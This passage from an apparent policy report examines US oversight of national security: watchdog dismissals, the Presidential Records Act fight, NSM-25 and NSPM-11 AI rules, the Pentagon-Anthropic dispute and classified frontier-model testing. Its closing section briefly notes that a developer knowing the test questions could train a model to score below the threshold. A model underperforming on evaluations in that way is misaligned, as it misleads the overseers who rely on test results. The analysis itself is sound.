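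Even if the notice only delays a dismissal, it gives committees a month to ask an inspector general which secret inquiries are open and what the office has found. A successor can read the files, but might not know which managers were reluctant to cooperate.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, concluded in 2014 that the bulk collection of telephone records lacked a sound legal basis. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed its three Democrats, leaving one member on a board that needs three to act. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton declared their dismissals void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The statute does not explicitly protect members from dismissal,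 but Walton inferred that protection from the board's purpose.

The D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's ruling on July 1, 2025 (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The appeals court heard the case on November 17, 2026, according to its list of recordings (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

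Walton's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) let Felten stay until January 29, 2026, at the latest. A victory would come too late for him to return under that order. A president can therefore disable a watchdog for most of a term even if the courts eventually rule against the dismissals.

### Who owns the White House files

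With fewer officials left to explain a program, newcomers depend more on its records. The Federal Records Act of 1950, one of two laws governing these records, covers agency files, including the Pentagon's and the CIA's, which generally stay with the agency when presidents change. Members of the public can request these files at any time under the Freedom of Information Act, though agencies can withhold classified material.

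The Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers the files of the president, the vice president and their advisers, including the National Security Council. Congress passed it after Richard Nixon made an agreement that would have allowed the eventual destruction of his White House tapes. Earlier presidents had treated their papers as private property, but the act gave the government ownership of presidential records, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) explains. The president must document official decisions and preserve the documents. The president controls the records while in office, and the National Archives takes over when the term ends.

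The public must wait at least five years to see these records, and a president can restrict some categories for up to twelve. An incumbent president can see a predecessor's files sooner if the office's current work requires information not available elsewhere. Congressional committees have a similar right to information they need for their work. A former president can try to block either request by claiming executive privilege, the right to keep certain presidential communications confidential. Obama's archive holds its copy of the Senate's interrogation report under these rules.

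A secret program usually leaves both agency and presidential records. The Pentagon keeps the test results and contracts, while the National Security Council may hold the only account of why the president approved the program and which objections he overruled. A new secretary of defense can therefore find out what the department built without learning why.

Under the older custom, new presidents had to ask their predecessors for papers. Foster and colleagues describe how the Kennedy administration wanted Eisenhower's records to answer a French claim that the United States had failed to support France and Britain against a Soviet nuclear threat in 1956. The custodian of Eisenhower's papers doubted that the request concerned national security and refused it, insisting that the secretary of defense ask Eisenhower personally. Kennedy's officials dropped the request, partly to stay on good terms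 with the former president.

The brief presents the views of 25 former officials from administrations of both parties, including Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when Bush authorized warrantless surveillance. They point out that council lawyers sometimes look up earlier legal advice to learn why officials made a decision. Such advice would have been valuable to a new administration assessing whether a surveillance program was lawful. The officials add that old files matter most when the outgoing team has not cooperated.

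### The Justice Department's opinion

On April 1, 2026, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the entire Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional and that Trump did not have to obey it. Unlike the opinions John Yoo wrote at the same office in support of Stellar Wind, Gaiser's was public within a day. By custom, the office's opinions bind the executive branch, but not the courts or Congress.

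According to the Congressional Research Service, Gaiser argued that Congress needs a constitutional power to pass any law and had none for this act. As evidence, he cited the two centuries in which presidents privately owned their records and Congress did not intervene. He also argued that the act strengthens Congress and weakens the president. CBS News' *Justice Department says law requiring president to turn over records* quotes him as calling the act "a permanent and burdensome regime" with no valid legislative purpose.

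The main obstacle to this argument is a 1977 Supreme Court decision upholding the law under which the government seized Nixon's papers. The court wrote that a president should not depend on a predecessor's "whim" for records of past decisions. Gaiser replied that that law covered one president's papers in extraordinary circumstances, and that the decision was wrong anyway.

Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* criticizes Gaiser's opinion for never mentioning the Property Clause of the Constitution, which lets Congress make rules for property belonging to the United States. That property normally includes the work of government employees. In 1978, Gaiser's office told Congress that declaring the president's official papers public property was "not subject to serious challenge". It also published three opinions on the act between 2004 and 2021 without questioning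 the act's validity.

Gaiser was right about the history. The courts held that Nixon had owned his papers when Congress took them, and in 2000 the government agreed to pay his estate $18 million. But Nixon owned them because no law had yet made a president's papers public property. Congress had passed such a law by the time Trump and his staff created theirs.

Gaiser's claim that the act strengthens Congress is also weak. The act gives Congress no right to a sitting president's records, and after the term it leaves them with the National Archives, which is part of the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service argues that even if the provision on committee access were invalid, courts would probably strike it down and keep the duty to preserve records. Michael Edney, a lawyer and more moderate critic of the act, told NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that Congress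 could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation law, but that the provisions on congressional access and public disclosure were constitutionally problematic.

### The injunction and the appeal

The day after Gaiser's opinion, the White House Counsel's Office told staff to follow it. The office made preservation voluntary and told staff not to keep text messages except in narrow circumstances, according to American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026). American Oversight, a watchdog group, and the American Historical Association sued together, and two other groups brought a second case. At a hearing on May 13, the government's lawyer could not tell Judge John Bates whether the White House would follow the act before disposing of records, according to Foretek's *Judge Challenges DOJ On Trump Records Act Defiance* (2026).

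Bates, a George W. Bush appointee, issued a preliminary injunction on May 20. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), he reasoned that Congress can regulate government property and the government's internal workings, and that the guidance probably broke the law. The guidance allowed some official business on personal devices but made no provision for saving the messages, although the act requires officials who use a private account to copy each message to an official one within 20 days. The guidance also did not indicate that the president would consult the head of the National Archives before destroying records.

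The injunction applies while the lawsuits continue. It covers the White House Office, the National Security Council, the U.S. DOGE Service and the president's advisers, according to American Oversight's *Trump and the Presidential Records Act* (2026). CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that it also covers Signal messages. Bates did not bind Trump or Vice President JD Vance personally. The injunction therefore protects a memorandum that an adviser writes for the president better than a note the president makes alone.

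The administration appealed, and three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard the case on October 16, 2026. John Bailey, the Justice Department's lawyer, warned that the files could give a later administration a way to embarrass former White House aides. Judge Cornelia Pillard called that "such a sad and such a partisan view," according to Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over 'sad' push* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report. The judges pointed out that a president who owned the records could sell or bequeath them, and Pillard suggested that a family member might then sell them to a hostile government. Judge Justin Walker was more skeptical of the act and asked whether an adversary could use AI to mine the stored records.

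Bailey's concern about embarrassment is also a reason for the British convention that keeps a former government's papers from ministers of another party. In Britain, though, the officials who wrote the advice stay and can summarize it for the new minister. White House advisers usually leave with the president, so if the papers went too, the successor might have neither.

The administration also argues that keeping the records is burdensome and discourages candid advice. *Brief of Amici Curiae by Former National Archives and Records Administration Officials* (2026) calls the burden minimal. The former national security officials wrote that the act had not made their advice less candid. They are good witnesses on this point because the act covered their own papers, although officials who held back out of caution may be unlikely to admit it.

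Edney thinks the administration wants the Supreme Court to decide the question while its own lawyers can still argue the case. If the president wins, the next administration could inherit a program without the White House records that explain it. CBS News noted that the act has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so even if he loses, preservation depends on staff complying and on someone noticing when they do not.

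### Conversations with chatbots

On October 29, 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked Trump for a closed briefing on how the White House preserves its exchanges with AI chatbots. According to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026), they cited press reports that Trump had "spent hours" in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Trump reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro.

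Raskin and Garcia argued that both the questions put to the chatbots and the chatbots' answers are presidential records. They also asked about supplier contracts, cybersecurity, access to the data and past incidents, and requested a briefing by November 11. As members of the minority, they could not compel the White House to answer.

They are probably right about the records. The act covers documents that the president or his advisers create or receive while doing official work, and a question about seizing a foreign leader is official work. But the rule that private messages must be copied to an official account within 20 days covers messages between individuals, so it may not apply to a conversation with software. The general duty to preserve records would still apply, but it sets no such deadline, and the company that runs the chatbot might hold the only copy in the meantime. Since Bates's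 injunction does not bind Trump personally, it would not clearly cover a conversation he had on his own.

Wilkinson reports that, under National Archives guidance, agencies should keep their use of AI and its results as records if they rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business, or put them into an agency system. Agencies judge for themselves when a use goes beyond personal convenience. An analyst who asks a model to shorten a report for private reading might reasonably keep nothing. If that summary helps a commander choose a target, the agency should keep it, but the analyst may have deleted it before anyone knew it would matter.

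A successor who wants to check a model's advice may need more than the saved answer. The successor would also need to know which version of the model produced it, what instructions the model had received and which documents it could search, because a later version may answer the same question differently.

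## National security AI rules under two administrations, 2024 to 2026

For about nineteen months, presidential rules required agencies to write down some of what a successor would need to know about their AI. In October 2024, three months before leaving office, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to list their riskiest uses every year. A companion document released the same month, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules. President Trump rescinded both on June 5, 2026, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

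Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, covered the intelligence agencies and any other agency that used AI in a national security system, a legal category that includes computers for intelligence, military command and weapons. It left out the Executive Office of the President, so it would not have applied to a president's own conversations with a chatbot.

### Banned and high-risk uses

The White House framework banned some uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. An intelligence report based only on AI output had to carry a warning. Humans had to stay involved in actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

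Agencies could put AI to "high-impact" uses if they followed minimum safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, civil rights, privacy or safety. Examples included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and using biometrics to identify people in real time for military action. A separate Pentagon directive covered autonomous weapons.

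Each agency decided which of its own uses met the definition. The Pentagon could have called the output of a targeting system like Maven a principal basis for a strike, or only one input among many. In the second case, the safeguards might not have applied.

NSPM-11's public text has no list of banned practices and no high-impact category. It bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and it requires them to respect constitutional rights and privacy law. Agencies already had most of these duties. Some of Biden's bans also covered only unlawful conduct, but his rules on casualty estimates, AI-written intelligence and nuclear decisions were more specific than a general requirement to obey the law.

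### Inventories, tests and waivers

The annual inventory would have helped new officials more than any other provision of NSM-25. Each agency had to list its high-impact AI uses every year, with the purpose, benefits and risks of each and what the agency was doing about the risks. The list went to the agency head and the president's national security adviser. In 1988 the Pentagon could not count its special access programs, so a single list like this would have been an improvement for a new secretary of defense.

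The inventory had gaps because the framework exempted most research not aimed at a particular application and set no rule for listing compartmented programs. An official who wanted to keep such a program out of the inventory could have argued that the national security adviser's staff were not on the program's access list.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. It was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. Where practicable, someone who had not worked on the system also had to evaluate it. The evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer, so this was not outside oversight, but the A-12 program lacked this kind of check for its first two years.

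NSPM-11 also requires testing but puts more emphasis on whether systems are secure, reliable and available when troops need them. It gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to send standard testing methods to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who would review them before any publication. The public text does not require an independent evaluator or specify when agencies should reject a system. Executive Order 14409 separately covers classified testing of frontier models.

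Both presidents allowed waivers, but for different things. Under Biden's framework, a chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to show in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, obstruct critical operations, or gravely damage national security. The agency head and the national security adviser had to be told of the waiver within three days.

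NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, but agency heads can waive this requirement for up to a year. They must report each waiver within 30 days to the president's science adviser and national security adviser. A new adviser could learn from these reports which supplier an agency had kept and why, but the reports need not describe how the agency tested the supplier's AI.

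### Who would have heard

Biden's framework added information to reports that Congress already received, though neither memorandum's public text orders a new report. A 2007 law requires privacy and civil liberties officers at the main security agencies to report regularly to congressional committees, and the framework required these officers to include every waiver and its justification. Legislators could therefore have learned that an agency had skipped a required test. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to publish the number of waivers each year. The public text of NSPM-11 requires nothing similar.

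Inside each agency, the framework divided responsibility among a chief AI officer, a board of senior officials, and oversight staff who reported directly to the agency head or deputy. It also called for whistleblower protections. NSPM-11 instead makes "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" accountable. Small Wars Journal (2026) called them "personally accountable", but the memorandum sets no penalty and assigns nobody to check on them.

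A newcomer can see whom to ask when the chain of command is clear. But commanders and agency heads change jobs often, so the person who approved a system may have left. Some of the specialist posts will survive NSPM-11 because Congress had already written duties for privacy officers and chief AI officers into law.

Each memorandum also has a classified annex. Biden's covered countering adversaries' use of AI, among other subjects, and gave agencies further tasks. Trump's was to address "sensitive national security issues". Either annex could contain an inventory, an exemption or a duty to brief Congress that the public text lacks.

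### NSM-25 after Biden

Most of the work that Biden ordered came due after he had left office. The deadlines below count from October 24, 2024.

| Task under NSM-25 and its framework | Deadline | President at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers form a coordination group | December 8, 2024 | Biden |
| Agencies have chief AI officers and governance boards | December 23, 2024 | Biden |
| Agencies issue guidance and apply the safeguards | April 22, 2025 | Trump |
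| Agencies send the president their first progress reports | July 21, 2025 | Trump |

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for NSM-25, and three days later he told officials to review everything done under that order. NSM-25 formally remained in effect for another sixteen months. It is unclear how many of the inventories and reports agencies produced in that time, or whether they published any waiver totals.

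The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". This is only weak evidence that agencies were following at least some of NSM-25, since a new administration might make the same complaint about rules that nobody had carried out.

The complaint has some basis, since the framework told chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in how agencies governed AI. There is less support in the text for the fact sheet's other charge, that NSM-25 encouraged dependence on single vendors, because Biden had asked for changes to procurement rules so that the government could buy from a wide range of AI companies.

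If agencies compiled inventories, they should still have copies, but the public rules no longer require updates. A secretary of defense who takes office in January 2029 might find a list that ends in 2025 or 2026, or no list.

### The documents Trump ordered

NSPM-11 rescinded the old rules immediately and gave officials until September 3, 2026, to finish three replacements: a revised directive on autonomous weapons, a policy on AI in national security systems, and the classified annex. As of early December, none of the three appears to be public, though the annex would be secret in any case. Officials may have missed the deadline, or they may have finished the documents and restricted access to them.

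The weapons directive, 3000.09, dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for developing and using autonomous weapons and aims to make failures rarer and less harmful. A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision of the directive shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The revision was still pending on July 24, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

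The directive allows waivers, and a legislative provision summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory would make the secretary of defense notify the defense committees within 30 days of issuing one. The notice would have to describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver would last. Congress would then learn about particular weapons, which NSPM-11 does not require. But the Pentagon writes the directive itself, and if the revised version let commanders field a weapon without a waiver, the provision would not require the secretary to notify Congress.

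The policy on national security systems matters more for the rest of the military's AI, including language models on classified networks. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these systems, was to write it with the White House budget office. NSPM-11 requires the policy to contain "implementation and reporting requirements" and, where appropriate, to follow the budget office's rules for ordinary agencies. Those rules include annual inventories and safeguards for high-impact AI, so the new policy could restore much of what Trump rescinded.

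In July the administration posted *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, but it governs the cybersecurity of these systems and is not the AI policy that NSPM-11 ordered.

An official arriving in summer 2026 would have had trouble working out which rules applied. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance" without listing it. But it directed agency heads to update their own policies only after the new guidance came out, which suggests that some older agency policies were to stay in effect until then.

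### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While the administration was preparing to replace the government's rules, one supplier, Anthropic, was trying to keep its own limits on the use of its Claude AI models. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

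In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude created a supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

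The department used a rarely used law on supply chain security against Anthropic, though it could have wound down its contracts with the company in the ordinary way, as Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, pointed out. The administration also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and barred defense contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

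Courts have disagreed about this. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on free speech and due process grounds and called the government's supporting record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

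Four weeks later the Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. The appeals court reviewed the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also considered the wider orders to agencies and contractors, so the rulings do not flatly contradict each other.

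On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

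The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about who should set limits. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI should not keep control over its lawful military uses. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and the company can change its terms whenever its interests change. It may also not know what its customer is doing on a classified network.

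But under an "any lawful use" clause, the government's lawyers decide in practice what the limit is. If a supplier to Stellar Wind had signed such a clause, it would have had little basis for refusing to help, because John Yoo's opinions held that the program was lawful. A contract that banned mass surveillance would have given the supplier grounds to refuse. A supplier did later affect the program, when a telephone company insisted on a court order.

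Anthropic's refusal also made the Pentagon's new contract terms a public issue, so legislators could ask about them without being given access to classified programs. But the refusal was a weak restraint on the military, because the Pentagon soon signed up eight other companies for its classified networks.

NSPM-11 then made it harder for suppliers to set limits. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or "prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on. Commanders have good reason to want that guarantee during an operation. However, a contract term that forbids certain uses arguably lets a company prevent use, so agencies may read the clause as ruling out terms like Anthropic's. A company that repeatedly insists on such terms could also lose its other national security contracts under the termination rule.

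### How much changed

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, sees the change as a removal of safeguards. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes NSPM-11's treatment of civil liberties as "lip service." Two Council on Foreign Relations experts take a milder view in the council's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz sees more continuity than change, and Nguyen wants Congress to write the policy into law.

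Horowitz's reading fits the general direction of the two memoranda. Both presidents wanted agencies to adopt commercial AI quickly and test it, left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's directive, and required agencies to review their guidance every year. EPIC has the stronger argument on specific safeguards, because the public rules no longer include the bans, the inventory or the waiver reports. The unpublished policy on national security systems could restore them, but Congress and the public cannot tell until someone outside the executive branch sees it.

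In NSM-25, Biden told agencies to send the president progress reports every year for at least five years, but the memorandum lasted less than two. Trump did not need a vote in Congress to end it, and nobody could sue to keep the inventory going, because NSM-25, like NSPM-11, states that it creates no enforceable rights. The next president can replace NSPM-11 just as easily, and could do so in a classified document.

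Executive branch rules sometimes last longer than this. The weapons directive has survived three changes of president since 2012 because each administration so far has chosen to keep or revise it, though any of them could have revoked it. President Obama's limit on CIA interrogations was just as easy to undo until Congress put it into law. Congress has begun to consider similar legislation for military AI. In July 2026, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

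## Classified testing of frontier models, 2026

NSPM-11 covers AI that national security agencies use. On June 2, 2026, three days before issuing it, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified government tests of companies' most capable models before release. The White House has explained the participation rules to a group of companies but has refused to publish them.

### How the testing is supposed to work

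*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, deals mainly with hacking. It gave 60 days to the Treasury Department, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks, to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret way of measuring how well a model can attack computers. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" within that time.

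The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could mean that the director sets the threshold, judges each model against it, or both. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before release to the partners, not before public release as news accounts often say, so the public may wait longer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an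 earlier draft allowed 90 days.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement. It gives no instructions for dealing with a model that proves dangerously good at hacking, and does not require anyone to report test results to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the system could miss important models if major developers declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow.

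Developers had reasons to cooperate with voluntary reviews. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic on June 12, and within 90 minutes the company suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). After seeing the government take a competitor's models off the market, a company might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

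The NSA is probably the strongest of the three agencies. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the order, points out that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

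### Classified or just unpublished

The order classifies the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the threshold is also classified, a sensible reading because the process produces the threshold. But the order does not classify the voluntary framework, which sets out how companies take part. On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been complete by the August 1 deadline, but would not describe it. The official added that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

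Four days later the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on September 1. The group stressed that it was not asking for the classified tests or thresholds. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

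On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the Executive Office of the President, told the group it was withholding all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The office cited the exemption for classified information as one reason for withholding the framework and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

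This seems to conflict with what the official said in August. Either that official was wrong, or the government has since classified at least part of the framework. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

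The government withheld the records but, as it does in these lawsuits, supplied an index describing each one without revealing its contents. The index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. It also lists 28 messages to AI companies (46 pages in total) naming the trusted partners that could have early access to a model. The messages begin on June 25, so the government was clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework.

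The remaining record is a draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24. The government cited it as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same order created. The index lists no fuller legal opinion and no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. The terms may not exist in writing, or the search may have missed them.

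### Who has seen the framework

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework. According to a Politico report summarized in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), they asked to keep comparing versions of their models during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. On August 4, officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies.

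Companies without an invitation did not learn what the White House's AI framework contained. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Some in the industry worried that companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

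Some of the contents leaked within days. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term. Agencies would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log who did. Several officials would share the review, so no single office would be responsible for it. These details come from people briefed at the meetings, and officials may have changed the text since.

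The logs would help an inspector general or a new agency head find out who had handled a model, but the division of responsibility would make it harder to find out who decided it was safe to release.

Protect Democracy, a plaintiff, alleges that Congress has not seen the rules either. Officials may have shown them privately to a few members, but legislators were still asking about them in October.

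### The testing center stops publishing

Before the order, the government's main office for testing frontier models was a small civilian center in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the center announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and confirmed updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That fall its name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

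The center also published some of its findings. Its September 2025 and May 2026 reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and described their security weaknesses. A new official or legislator could read these reports without a clearance.

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing evaluations while agencies carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The White House did not confirm the instruction,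 but *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported five months later that the center had stopped publishing.

The center's leadership was also unstable. In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since then.

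In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI policy. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who asked not to be named, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

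Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Supporters think the center could gain influence and perhaps money, which it needs because its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Both predictions could come true, but neither has been confirmed so far.

The move also creates a problem for the next administration. If the center's senior testers give up career jobs at the Commerce Department for White House posts, they could leave in January 2029 along with the officials they advised. An informal reporting line may produce few written records, so a new commerce secretary might not be able to tell whether a test result had changed after the White House saw it.

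### Congress asks for more

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected within weeks of the Journal's story. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the center work alongside the agency and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings helped American companies and discouraged businesses from using unsafe Chinese models. By August, other members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

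Congress had some leverage over GOLD EAGLE. Companies that share information about cyber threats rely on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them. A senior official said in July that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections. Legislators could therefore have asked to see the clearinghouse's terms before voting on renewal, much as senators used General Hayden's 2006 nomination to lead the CIA to get a briefing on warrantless surveillance. The administration later cited the 2015 act as one reason for withholding the framework.

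*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework. On September 14 Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, sought a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests frontier models, keeps advanced chips from China, and is preparing for cyberattacks that use AI. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) notes that his statement did not give a date for the briefing or name the officials who would attend.

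The briefing Schumer proposed for the whole Senate would have suited a Congress about to face an election, because most senators would still have been in office in January 2027 and could have told new colleagues what to ask for. The Gang of Eight, by contrast, can lose several members at once. As minority leader, though, Schumer could not make the administration hold the briefing.

*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials in October about the AI industry's influence on the framework. The senators had good reason to ask, because the companies that would undergo the reviews had commented on a draft and won at least one concession.

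From January 2027 a new committee chair can call hearings and seek a subpoena, which gives the chair's requests more force than a letter from the minority. But the administration has no general duty to send a new chair the answers it gave the previous Congress. A classified test, like the purchase of a model for a classified network, also does not by itself trigger the special notices for secret programs. The intelligence committees can demand information about the NSA's intelligence activities, but the agency could argue that testing an American company's product is not an intelligence activity.

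The same argument would help the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. If testing commercial models is not an intelligence activity, the limits on the GAO's access to intelligence records do not apply, and the GAO has a fairly strong claim to see the test results.

### The reasons for secrecy

There is a good case for classifying the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks the NSA thinks AI can carry out. The administration says it derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, which is a plausible reason to withhold them. Hackers could also use the names to decide where to look for a powerful model that the public does not have yet.

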